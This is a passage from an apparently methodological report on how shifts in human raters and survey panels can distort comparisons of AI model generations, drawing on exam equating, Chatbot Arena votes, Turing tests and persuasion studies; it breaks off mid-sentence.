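NAEP tested students again in 1988 to settle the matter and published its analysis in 1990. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reported that the large declines probably arose because the 1984 questions appeared in a different context in 1986. Reading proficiency did fall slightly at all three ages and had recovered by 1988, but NAEP's report described these results as "not fully understood". Zwick (1992), one of the analysts, later wrote that the apparent drop resulted "in part" from changes in order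 and context. Chall may therefore have been partly right, though the true decline was much smaller than it first appeared.

A persuasion study could make the same mistake with an unaltered model if the researchers lengthened the questionnaire or redesigned the chat window between waves. Using 20 old models would not prevent this error, because the new set-up would affect all of them. The researchers could avoid it by running A under both set-ups in the same wave. Suppose A scored 10 last year, and this year scores 9 under the old set-up and 7 under the new one. The new set-up accounts for 2 of the 3 lost points and the panel for 1.

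The 1990 report also recommended that NAEP wait until new questions had appeared in two consecutive assessments before using them to measure long-term trends. The equivalent for AI models is to run B beside A for two waves before B replaces A as the anchor. The group can then check whether both models give the same estimate of drift between those waves. Kolen recommends a similar check, in which a new test shares one set of questions with one earlier version and a different set with another. Liu, Guo and Dorans (2014) found that linking a test to several earlier versions showed promise for making scores more consistent (*A Comparison of Raw-to-Scale Conversion Consistency Between Single- and Multiple-Linking*).

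Replacing the anchor at every wave has a cost, because the errors of successive links add up. Suppose that each wave has 1,000 new people per arm, and that A links waves 1 and 2, B links waves 2 and 3, and so on up to wave 5. The total drift then depends on eight model averages and on the control groups of the first and last waves, so its standard error is:

25 × √(10 / 1,000) = 2.5

If the group instead runs A again in wave 5 and compares the result directly with wave 1, the standard error is only 1.6. One very old model is therefore worth re-running occasionally, even when a newer one is the regular anchor.

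### Re-marking last year's essays

Essay exams are a closer parallel to re-testing an old model than multiple-choice exams are. A multiple-choice question has a fixed answer, but people mark essays, and their standards can change. If this year's students get lower marks than earlier students on the same essay question, they may have written worse essays, or the markers may have been stricter.

In 1999, Tate proposed that the new markers also re-mark a random sample of the previous year's answers. Exam boards call this trend scoring, and *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes it as common practice. The answers are identical, so a systematic change in the marks must come from the markers. In a study of AI models, the unwanted change also comes from the people who give the scores. The panel corresponds to the markers, and an old model's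 output corresponds to an old answer.

Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, studied this on an educator licensing exam with 80 multiple-choice questions and 7 written ones. The exam board had reused two complete versions. For each version, new markers re-marked the written answers of more than 500 earlier candidates, mixed in with new candidates' answers.

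On the first version, the new markers lowered the earlier candidates' average total from 85.2 to 84.3 out of 114, although the answers were unchanged. New candidates averaged 83.8, so they seemed 1.4 points weaker than the earlier candidates under the original marks but only 0.5 points weaker when the same markers scored both groups. On the second version, the new markers were more generous, raising the earlier candidates' average from 81.2 to 82.0 and reducing the new candidates' lead from 1.7 points to 0.9. In both cases, the change of markers accounted for about half of the apparent difference or more, even though written answers made up only 30% of the total score.

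The markers' standards changed more for some answers than for others. On the first version, they were stricter mainly with average answers. On the second, they were more lenient with below-average answers, and the resulting error exceeded 1.5 points at the bottom of the scale. If panels change in a similar way, re-testing a mediocre old model may show little about how people's responses to a much better model have changed. Exam boards avoid this problem by re-marking hundreds of answers of varying quality.

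A testing programme can save the work of re-marking by using only the multiple-choice questions as the anchor. When Liao and colleagues tried this, they found overall errors of between 0.73 and 0.93 points, and the programme they studied regarded anything above 0.5 as large. The multiple-choice and written parts measured related but different skills, with a correlation of about 0.7. Similarly, if a research group asked people in each wave how much they trust AI and adjusted persuasion scores accordingly, much of the drift could remain unless trust predicts persuasion very closely.

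Re-marking by one marker instead of the usual two worked much better, with errors of between 0.27 and 0.41 points. But the adjusted scores were still slightly too high for weak candidates and slightly too low for strong ones. In the normal procedure, an expert stepped in when two markers disagreed by more than one point, which could not happen with a single marker. A persuasion study that gave its old model shorter conversations to save money would risk a similar distortion.

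*Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests* (Kim, Walker and McHale, 2008) found that re-marked essays gave about as much equating error as an equivalent-groups design, in which comparable groups of students take the two versions. Randomly assigning participants to A and B in the same wave is an equivalent-groups design.

Some evidence suggests that drift among essay markers is small. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, the testing company Measurement Incorporated's summary of its own research, reports that essay marking became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on scales spanning more than 400 points. But this is weak evidence that a persuasion panel will be steady, because exam markers apply a common scoring standard while panel members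 simply react.

### Where exams and AI studies differ

Most persuasion studies can't use the Tucker method, because it requires the correlation between a person's response to model A and the same person's response to model B. Each participant usually talks to only one model per issue, since the first conversation may already have changed their opinion. Researchers can still compare averages, but they can't measure the correlation. This is less of a problem in a mathematics test, where a student can answer all the shared questions and all the new ones in a single sitting without becoming much better at mathematics.

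Exam boards also try to keep shared questions secret, but Liao and colleagues warn that students tend to remember essay questions, and that advance knowledge of them will bias the comparison. A public AI model is like an exam question that anyone can practise on for a year. Panel members may have used A at home for months before wave 2, and may already recognise the arguments it often makes.

Test developers write each new version to the same specification as the last, while AI developers want their new models to be different. Equating corrects for differences in difficulty but not in content. Moses lists several requirements, including that both versions measure the same thing with equally high reliability and that scores convert in the same way whichever group of students the exam board uses. He treats these as ideals that even good exams only approach. For tests that differ more, linking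 gives weaker results, which may hold only for the group that took them. B's projected score of 12, which depends on parallel drift, is this weaker kind of link.

An exam board also owns the text of its shared questions and can reprint them exactly, but a research group that uses A through a company's servers depends on the company to keep A unchanged.

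## Have people's responses to unchanged AI systems drifted?

Re-testing an old model is worthwhile only if panels change enough to distort comparisons. This happened on the website Chatbot Arena, where visitors became much more likely over 15 months to reject answers from models whose versions had not changed. Evidence from other settings is weaker and mixed, and none of it concerns persuasion.

### Harsher verdicts on the same models

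Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's public log of votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept dated snapshots and models with published weights, and excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 fixed pairs, in which neither model's version changed.

The researchers compared each pair only with itself at other dates, using the equation:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = α(pair) + β × months since May 2023

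α(pair) is a separate constant for each pair that accounts for how good its two models are, and β is the average monthly change within pairs. They estimated β at 1.71 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.18. That is a fast rise, given that only 17.1% of all votes on these pairs were "both are bad". The share rose in each of fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

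The direction of the change is clearer than its speed. Visitors cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and most pairs stayed on the site for only a few months, so the long-term trend comes from linking many short, overlapping trends. Pairs that visitors judged over at least six months show a rise of only 1.10 points a month. Chen and colleagues estimated each month separately and found a rise of 17.8 points from May 2023 to August 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. A rise of between 1 and 2 points a month fits all of these results.

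The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties hardly changed. Among visitors who chose an answer, the stronger model's share of wins had a trend of 0.00 points a month in 2024. The 95% confidence interval for the change over those seven months is −1.9 to 1.9 points, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023, falling by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when the site had few voters and few models.

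The drift doesn't show in the site's overall figures because better models and harsher voters roughly offset each other. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, with ties counting as half a win. Yet "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total at the start and 20.6% at the end.

### Did the questions, the models' settings or the website change?

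Visitors write their own prompts, so verdicts on a fixed pair of models could also become harsher because people ask harder questions. Verdicts could also change if providers altered a model's serving settings or the website changed its layout. Chen and colleagues tested each possibility by adjusting for it or by counting only votes it was less likely to affect.

| Votes counted | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
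|---|---|
| All fixed pairs | 1.71 |
| All, adjusted for the type of prompt and conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| Pairs of dated OpenAI or Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| Pairs of models with published weights | 2.12 |
| Pairs of models with stable answer lengths | 1.16 |
| All, within periods between major website changes | 2.61 |
| All, within periods between any website changes | 1.03 |

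The rise remains after every check, but the check on prompts is incomplete because the log contains only labels for features such as language, code and difficulty, not the prompt text. The closest thing to a fixed set of questions is a group of prompts that many visitors sent. The rise in that group was 1.61 points a month, with a standard error of 0.96, so it could be zero.

Chen and colleagues also estimated that unrecorded differences between prompts would have to be 36 times as strong as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend. This estimate assumes that even complete information about the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes. If such information could explain 10%, the unrecorded differences would need to be only 2.7 times as strong as the recorded ones.

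Serving settings are harder to check from outside. The researchers tracked the length of each model's answers, which a new system prompt or output limit would often change. Answer length was stable for only 8 of the 40 models they checked. Answers from a fixed snapshot of Claude 3 Opus became 3.2% shorter each month, and those from Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public, became 5.9% longer. Some of these shifts may be due to changes in what visitors asked.

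Altered settings probably explain little of the rise. It was smaller in pairs of models with stable lengths, which might suggest that altered settings caused part of it, but visitors also rejected these pairs less often to begin with, at 11.9% of votes. In proportion to the average, the monthly rise was about 10% both for these pairs and for all pairs.

The website's code changed 56 times, 11 of them substantially. If the new layouts had made visitors harsher, the share of "both are bad" votes should have jumped on those dates. The share moved up or down by an average of 1.6 points at the major changes, the same as at 36 placebo dates.

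In the last week of the data, starting 7 August 2024, "both are bad" votes on fixed pairs rose by almost 9 points. Traffic also rose that week, from about 5,800 to 7,500 votes a day, and a new top-rated model appeared. Without that week, the trend is still 1.56 points a month, but a research group that ran its whole second wave that week would have found a far harsher panel than in July. Shocks that affect all models in the same week are common enough on the site that ignoring them would have reduced the standard error of the main trend from 0.18 to 0.07. A wave that lasts several weeks is less exposed to them.

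### Did individual voters become harsher?

Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month and found that their "both are bad" votes on fixed pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though with a standard error of 0.68. Stricter people replacing more lenient ones would not by itself produce these rises, because it would not change each person's own verdicts.

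Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. With each later month of arrival, the chance that a person's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points. Practice on the site cannot explain this, because these people had no recorded practice.

A single change that affected both groups is a simpler explanation than two separate causes, such as practice for the regular voters and a stricter type of newcomer. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards rose as they got used to better AI, on the site or elsewhere.

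However, the log identifies voters by network address, so a family or an office can appear as one voter, and a person who changes address can appear as a newcomer. If many supposed newcomers had voted before, practice could still explain some of their harshness.

The researchers also tested whether seeing a strong model makes people's next verdict harsher. Because the website chose which models each voter saw, the researchers could relate each verdict to the strength of the models in that voter's previous comparison. They found no such effect: for each 100 points of extra rating in the previous comparison, the chance of a "both are bad" verdict changed by −0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. This fits the idea that people form their standards slowly over many experiences, but it doesn't show that better AI caused the drift. The average quality of models on the site rose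 almost in a straight line with time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would explain the drift equally well.

The votes also don't show whether people demanded more of an answer or noticed more of its faults. A developer might care about the difference, because if people noticed more faults, the later voters' lower scores would be more accurate.

### How well did other models' votes correct the drift?

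Chen and colleagues then tested whether unchanged models can serve as anchors for one another. For each of 18 models with many votes, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include the model and subtracted it from the votes on the model's own pairs. For example, if rejections of the other pairs rose by 10 points between two months and those of the model's pairs rose by 11, 1 point would remain.

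Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, with rejections rising by an average of 1.40 points a month. The correction reduced that average to 0.19 points, removing about 86% of the drift. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward trend, so drift need not be exactly parallel across models.

The correction works whatever the cause of the shared drift, so its success is not evidence that the voters caused it. A general move to harder prompts would also affect all the pairs, and the correction would remove that effect too. The result does make it unlikely that 17 models each got worse for separate reasons.

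The size of the drift may not carry over to a persuasion study. Arena's visitors chose to spend time comparing chatbots, and the data end in August 2024. A person who rejects more answers isn't necessarily harder to persuade. The models also answered new prompts each time, whereas a stricter test would show people the same saved answers.

### Researchers who rated the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, used a saved item of this kind. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas from 0 to 10 in each of two waves, typically about three weeks apart. An AI system had written six of the ideas, and the seventh came from a published paper and appeared in both waves, which the participants did not know in advance. Between the waves, the team used the first ratings to improve how the system chose its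 ideas.

The AI ideas in the second wave scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first, but the repeated idea's score also rose, by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). After the team subtracted each participant's change on the repeated idea, the difference in the AI ideas' scores between waves was −0.16 points (interval −0.77 to 0.45).

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system's apparent gains disappeared once they accounted for drift, but their data do not establish this. The repeated idea's rise could be due to chance, so the study has not shown that participants' standards drifted. It also has not shown that the new AI ideas were no better, because the corrected interval still allows a gain larger than the original 0.29.

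The sample was too small to settle either question. People vary so much in how they re-rate an idea that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could confidently call it a real change of view. A study would need about 200 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average drift of 0.44 points. Whether the rise is statistically significant also depends on how outliers are handled. Across eight methods, the average rise ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 points and the p-value from 0.036 to 0.226.

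The choice of anchor may have mattered too. The repeated idea was written by people and scored much higher than the AI ideas, so it was not very similar to what it was meant to correct. By coincidence, an average of 2.78 of the six AI ideas also appeared in both waves. Among the remaining AI ideas, about 54% of the total, scores rose by 0.57 points. If each idea counts equally, the repeated AI ideas must have changed by about:

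(0.29 − 0.54 × 0.57) / 0.46 ≈ −0.04

This rough calculation suggests that ratings of unchanged AI ideas hardly moved. With those ratings as the baseline, the new ideas would have looked about 0.6 points better instead of no better.

The team also gave 24 other researchers the same seven ideas in both waves. Their ratings rose by only 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the survey does not raise ratings. But anything else that changed between the waves could also have affected this group, so the result is equally evidence against drift from any other cause. The interval still includes 0.44, however.

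### A change of reviewers that hid an improvement

Changing who gives the scores can move them by much more than any of these shifts. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for micro1, a recruitment firm. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026 on a checklist covering nine areas, such as delays and conversation structure. One reviewer scored part of every batch, and a second joined in late May and scored about half of each batch from then on.

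On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. By 10 August, this reviewer was scoring 43% of the recordings, which lowered the average by:

0.43 × 0.79 ≈ 0.34 standard deviations

Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by only 0.13, but it rose by 0.48 after Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who had scored each recording. Over the whole study, the raw trend was almost flat, at 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the adjusted trend was 0.102. The first reviewer's scores alone gave a similar trend of 0.124, so the improvement does not depend on the adjustment.

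The study shows how a change of raters can hide a change in the AI. It does not measure drift in people's responses to an unchanged system, because the firm updated the agent three times during these months. Zhang and Esposito also had to assume that each reviewer's standards stayed the same. If both reviewers had become more lenient, the agent would have seemed to improve even if it had not. The firm could have checked this by asking the reviewers in August to re-score some of the March recordings, as exam boards do with old essays.

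The second reviewer was stricter only about some things. The gap was 1.40 standard deviations for delays but only 0.13 for the structure of the conversation, and this reviewer flagged fewer critical failures than the first. Subtracting a single number for strictness would therefore have left errors in most of the individual scores.

One strict person has little influence on the average rating of a panel of 1,000, but a change in recruitment could lower it by bringing in many strict people. Suppose that people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that people as strict as the second reviewer replace a fifth of the panel. The average rating then falls by 0.2 × 0.79 × 25 ≈ 4 points.

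### ELIZA as a repeated reference

ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, replies according to simple written rules. Researchers can run it on their own computers, so no provider can alter it. It has appeared in several recent Turing tests, in which a person chats by text and decides whether the other party is a human or a machine.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a Turing test on a public website, where players judged ELIZA to be human in 22% of 171 games. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, recruited paid participants instead and again got 22%. Participants also judged real humans to be human at nearly the same rate in both studies, 66% and 67%. These results seem to count against drift.

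The match is less informative than it looks. About 100 people judged ELIZA in the second study, so the true difference between the two rates could be as much as 10 points in either direction. Players in the first study could also return for more games, while participants in the second played only once, so the fairer comparison is with first games on the website, in which ELIZA passed 15% of the time. Its pass rate in the second study was 7 points higher than that, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The studies also drew on different kinds of people, so a difference between the groups could have offset a change in standards.

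GPT-3.5 passed 14% of 28 games in the first study, with the prompt that worked best for GPT-4, and 50% in the second, with a slightly revised prompt. If the new judges had simply been easier to fool, ELIZA's pass rate should have risen too, but it did not. A likelier cause is that the two studies tested different models under the name GPT-3.5, because the second used a snapshot from January 2024, which did not exist when the first took place. The revised prompt may also have helped, although GPT-4 gained only about 4 points with it.

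In *Judging the Judges*, a later study by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 50 participants read transcripts of other people's conversations and identified ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time. This implies a pass rate of 12%, but the drop from 22% is not evidence of drift, because reading a conversation is a different task from having one. The study does suggest that the makeup of the panel matters. Readers agreed with the original judge's verdict 68% of the time when both came from the same population, compared with 55% in an earlier study that used different populations.

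ELIZA alone would be a poor anchor for comparing modern models. Most people already recognise it as a machine, so its score has little room to fall, and it does not converse like those models.

### Does taking part change how people respond?

Panel conditioning is one possible cause of drift. Pew Research Center found little sign of it in surveys, but people may learn to judge AI more easily than they learn to answer a questionnaire.

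On Chatbot Arena, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to vote "both are bad" than less experienced voters in the same month. This may not be an effect of practice, since frequent voters may have been stricter from the start. Following the same voters over time is a better guide. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier votes, the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes within voters fell from 1.90 to 1.50 points, so practice might account for about a fifth of the rise.

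Players in Jones and Bergen's 2023 study became better at telling humans from machines as they played more games. Participants in Rathi and colleagues' study did not improve over 50 transcripts, perhaps because they received no feedback until the end.

Practice may also affect results for some systems more than others. In first games in 2023, one version of GPT-4 passed 43% of the time and ELIZA 15%, a gap of 28 points. The published totals imply pass rates of about 28% and 24% in later games, a gap of about 4 points. Practice may not be the only reason the gap shrank, because the people who kept playing were not a random selection. But if practice contributed, a panel of experienced participants could find a different gap between the same systems than a panel of new ones.

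Persuasion studies have a further problem because part of a conversation's effect can last a month. Suppose model A moves people by 10 points, and 4 of those points remain when they return. If they talk to A about the same issue again and move another 7 points, their final ratings will be 11 points above those of a control group that has never talked to A. Researchers would then overestimate A's current effect unless they adjusted for opinions at the start of the second wave. Using new issues avoids this leftover effect, but participants may still recognise A's style of argument.

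### Telling changed people from changed membership

In the puzzle, re-testing A showed a fall from 10 points to 7 but not why it happened. Comparing returning participants with new ones helps narrow down the cause.

If A's effect falls by the same amount among new and returning participants, the most likely explanation is a wider change in people's responses, as on Chatbot Arena. A change in who joins could affect only the new participants' results, and experience from earlier sessions could affect only those of returning participants.

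If the results differ, the comparison alone cannot show why. Returning participants have had practice, but they may also be different kinds of people from this year's recruits. The research group can separate these two explanations by recruiting extra people in the first wave and randomly assigning some of them to wait until the second wave for their first session. Suppose A's effects in wave 2 are as follows.

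| Participants in wave 2 | Recruited | Tested before | A's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | Last year | Yes | 7 |
| Held back | Last year | No | 8 |
| New | This year | No | 6 |

The people held back were recruited with those who gave A its 10 last year, and they have had no practice in the study. They give A an 8, so changes in people's lives or in the world lowered the score by 2 points. Returning participants rate A 1 point lower than the people held back do, and chance aside, that point comes from having taken part before. New participants rate A 2 points lower than the people held back do, because the kind of people who join has changed.

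A research group that used only returning participants would measure a drift of −3, with −2 from the wider change and −1 from practice. A group that recruited new people for each wave would measure −4, with −2 from the wider change and −2 from recruitment. Each group could use its figure to correct A's score on its own panel, but not on the other's. Without the people held back, the researchers would see only that returning participants scored 1 point higher than new ones. They might conclude that practice makes people easier to persuade, when it makes them harder to persuade.

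This design works only if similar people drop out of the returning and held-back groups. People who found last year's session dull may be less willing to come back than those who have not yet had one. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving the held-back group an unrelated survey of the same length in wave 1, and by comparing the first-wave answers of those who stayed and those who left.

Testing for an effect of practice is also expensive because it requires many participants. Each comparison between two groups of participants involves four averages, as the drift estimate does. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 1-point effect with 80% probability takes about 19,600 people per arm, or about 7,000 after adjusting for starting opinions.

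Changes in panel membership are easier to handle when researchers can measure them. If the new panel has fewer people who initially oppose a policy, the researchers can calculate A's effect separately for opponents and for everyone else, then weight the two results by last year's proportions. This doesn't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how easily people trust a machine.

None of these comparisons shows what caused the 2-point fall among the people held back. To find out, researchers have to vary the suspected cause themselves. Chen and colleagues propose randomly assigning people to use stronger or weaker AI on similar tasks, then asking everyone to judge the same saved answers. If the people who used the stronger AI judged the answers more harshly, exposure to better models would be a cause of drift. A later follow-up could show how long the effect lasts.

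## Which persuasion and sycophancy studies have compared model generations on the same people?

Several persuasion studies have tested older and newer models on the same panel in the same wave. They usually assign each participant at random to one model, so each model is tested on different people from that panel. A few studies also ran one model in two waves, but none of those described here presents the repeat as a measure of panel drift.

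In 2024, Anthropic compared three generations of its Claude models in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared models of very different sizes in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. The other three studies appeared in earlier sections.

| Study | Models | Participants | Dates | Model run more than once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
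| Anthropic | Claude 1.3, 2 and 3 Opus; Claude Instant 1.2 and 3 Haiku | 3,832 | Published April 2024 | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2024 | 24, including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus | 25,982 | April–May 2024 | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 19, including GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | 42,357 | December 2024–May 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 |
| *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3, Grok 4 | 19,145 | August and November 2025 | Grok 4 |
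| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 | 6,923 | October 2025–May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (opinions, then donations) |

The 2025 study's headline figure of 76,977 participants counts each person once for every one of its three experiments they joined. Hackenburg and colleagues report 42,357 individuals, which means that many took part in more than one experiment.

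### Generations compared within one wave

Anthropic had its models write arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on little-debated topics, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and then rated their support again. Each model wrote four arguments per claim, one for each of four prompts, and three people judged each argument, so a model's score is based on 56 × 4 × 3 = 672 ratings.

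Each generation scored higher than the one before. Claude 2 beat Claude 1.3, Claude 3 Opus beat Claude 2, and among the smaller models Claude 3 Haiku beat Claude Instant 1.2. The trend is consistent, but it includes only three comparisons between one company's models and covers written arguments, not conversations.

As a control, Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their opinions barely moved. This control doesn't measure how far opinions on an unsettled topic would move if people answered twice without reading an argument. All the scores may therefore be somewhat too high, but the error would be the same for every model and wouldn't change their order. Anthropic also published the arguments, so researchers could show the same texts to new readers.

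In the 2024 scaling study, 24 models wrote 720 messages on ten US political issues, and each participant read at most one message. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.77 points. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points per unit of the natural log of parameter count, so a model ten times as large was about 2.9 points more persuasive (1.26 × ln 10). Yet GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model that is probably less than a fortieth of their size. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models' advantage came largely from writing coherently and keeping to the assigned position, which the best models already did perfectly. The study compared models by size rather than age, so it does not measure a trend across generations.

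The clearest comparison of two versions of one product is the third experiment in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to GPT-4o as it stood on 6 August 2024 or on 27 March 2025. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive in this direct comparison. The effects estimated separately for each version, 8.62 and 11.76 points, imply a slightly smaller gap, but they come from a different analysis. Because the experiment tested both versions on the same panel in the same weeks, panel drift can't explain the gap.

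The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than two models that researchers believe are considerably larger, GPT-4.5 (10.51 points) and Grok-3 (9.05 points). However, the share of its claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor's.

### Grok 4 in August and November

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* comes closest to the design this report describes. In August 2025, its researchers tested one model each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In November, they recruited from the same website, Prolific, and tested newer models from the first three companies but retested xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 can therefore serve as an anchor, although the researchers included it as one of the four leading models of the time and did not use it this way.

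Both waves included conversations about raising the US minimum wage. The effects below are the percentage-point increases in the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side. The last column subtracts Grok 4's change from each company's change.

| Company | August | November | Change | Change relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15.9 (Sonnet 4) | 16.7 (Sonnet 4.5) | +0.8 | +2.8 |
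| Google | 14.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 13.6 (Gemini 3) | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| OpenAI | 11.7 (GPT-4.1) | 14.5 (GPT-5) | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| xAI | 12.7 (Grok 4) | 10.7 (Grok 4) | −2.0 | 0 |

Google's newer model looks slightly less persuasive than its older one without the anchor, but slightly more persuasive with it. However, Grok 4's fall has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it could be due to chance. The researchers also changed the experiment between the waves.

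In August, every chatbot that discussed the minimum wage argued against raising it, whatever the participant thought. In November, each chatbot argued against the participant's view, so some argued for raising it. The change applied to Grok 4 as well as the other models, and subtracting Grok 4's fall would correct for the change if it affected all models equally.

The models' leads over Grok 4 probably depended on which side the chatbots argued. In November, across both of the study's issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Grok 4 by 9.3 points when they argued for a policy but only 3.9 when they argued against one. In August, when the minimum-wage chatbots only argued against the policy, Claude Sonnet 4 led Grok 4 by 3.2 points. That is only 0.7 points less than the November lead for arguing against a policy, so the +2.8 in the table may come mostly from the new mix of positions. The same check reduces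 Google's gain from 1.5 to 0.2 points but leaves OpenAI's at about 5. These figures are rough because the November leads also include conversations about immigration and come from people who disagreed with the chatbot at the start.

OpenAI's gain between generations depends on the prompt. Half of the chatbots were simply told to persuade. The other half got an information prompt, which told them to use facts and evidence and was the instruction that worked best in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Across both issues, GPT-4.1 beat Grok 4 by 2.3 points with the plain prompt, and GPT-5 beat it by 10.0. With the information prompt, GPT-4.1 trailed Grok 4 by 2.9 points and GPT-5 trailed it by 2.7. A researcher who used only one prompt would have reported either a large improvement with the plain prompt or almost none with the information prompt.

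### Repeats in the 2025 and 2026 experiments

All three of the 2025 experiments also included GPT-4o, and the last two included GPT-4.5. The last two drew on the same 697 political statements, used the same eight persuasion strategies and recruited from Prolific. Both included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with no extra training, so comparing its effects in the two could give a fairly clean estimate of panel drift, though only over a few months. The article uses these results to study how training affects persuasion, not whether the panel changed.

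GPT-4.5 would be a riskier anchor. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 56% of the claims it made with the information prompt were accurate in the second experiment and 72% in the third. With other prompts, the share rose from 70% to 82%. Participants didn't rate these claims, so a change in their standards can't explain the rise. OpenAI may have altered the model or its serving settings, participants may have steered the conversations differently, or the fact-checking model may have scored the two sets of claims differently. A research group that sees a shift of this size in an anchor's text should find the cause before attributing a change in the anchor's persuasion score to panel drift.

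The 2026 project tested newer models as they became available, so the choice of model depended on the date. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about three months after the typical conversation in the first two experiments. If its score differed from that of a model in those experiments, the cause could be the model, a change in the panel, or both. Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful difference in their estimates between experiments, and AI's overall effect on opinions stayed at about 13 points. This could mean that neither the models' persuasiveness nor the panel changed, or that more persuasive models were tested on a more resistant panel.

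The same project nearly collected the data needed to separate these explanations. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted their participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again. AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. If some of these people had then talked to one of the original models about a new issue, the researchers could have measured drift among returning participants with little of the first conversation's effect remaining.

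### Sycophancy experiments compare instructions

The sycophancy experiments with human participants described in the first section compare chatbots that researchers made more or less sycophantic, usually by changing the chatbots' instructions. They do not compare a model with its successor.

This design works well for measuring how sycophancy affects people, because the chatbots differ in little else. It doesn't show whether new models are more sycophantic than old ones, since a company's next release may also differ from the last in accuracy, length and tone. But a research group could use one of the old chatbots as an anchor by running it again with the same prompt, alongside a new release with its default settings, and asking the same questions about both.

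### Why separate studies make a weak comparison

If few studies run old and new models together, researchers can instead compare results from separate studies of each generation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies. Five comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four used GPT-4 models and three used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

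The differences between these families were not statistically significant (p = 0.596), but so few comparisons could easily have missed a real difference. The estimate for the GPT-3 family ranged from 0.25 standard deviations less persuasive than GPT-4 models to 0.12 more. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier examples, this range runs from about 6 points less persuasive to 3 points more. The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o would fit within it.

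When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for topic and for whether people read one message or had a conversation, the differences became significant. The GPT-3 family appeared 0.22 standard deviations more persuasive than the GPT-4 family, and Claude 0.24 less. They warn that this analysis may fit chance patterns, because it estimates six quantities from 12 results.

The studies also overlap too little for the adjustment to work well. All the GPT-3 studies used single messages, and all the Claude studies used conversations. Single messages about health were the only combination of format and topic tested with both GPT-3 and GPT-4. In the GPT-3 study, Mechanical Turk workers judged how effective pro-vaccination messages seemed. In the GPT-4 study, Prolific participants read health stories and reported their support for policies and their intentions. A difference between these results could come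 as easily from the people, the texts or the questions as from the models.

The human persuaders vary too. Each result in the meta-analysis is the gap between AI and human persuaders, so a model looks weaker if it is compared with more persuasive people. In the 2026 experiments, AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points but champion debaters by only 4.6.

The choice of political issues alone can shift a score by as much as the choice of model. In the 2024 scaling study, models' average effects varied between issues with a standard deviation of 2.32 points. If two studies each tested the same model on a different random set of ten issues, the gap between its two scores would have a standard deviation of:

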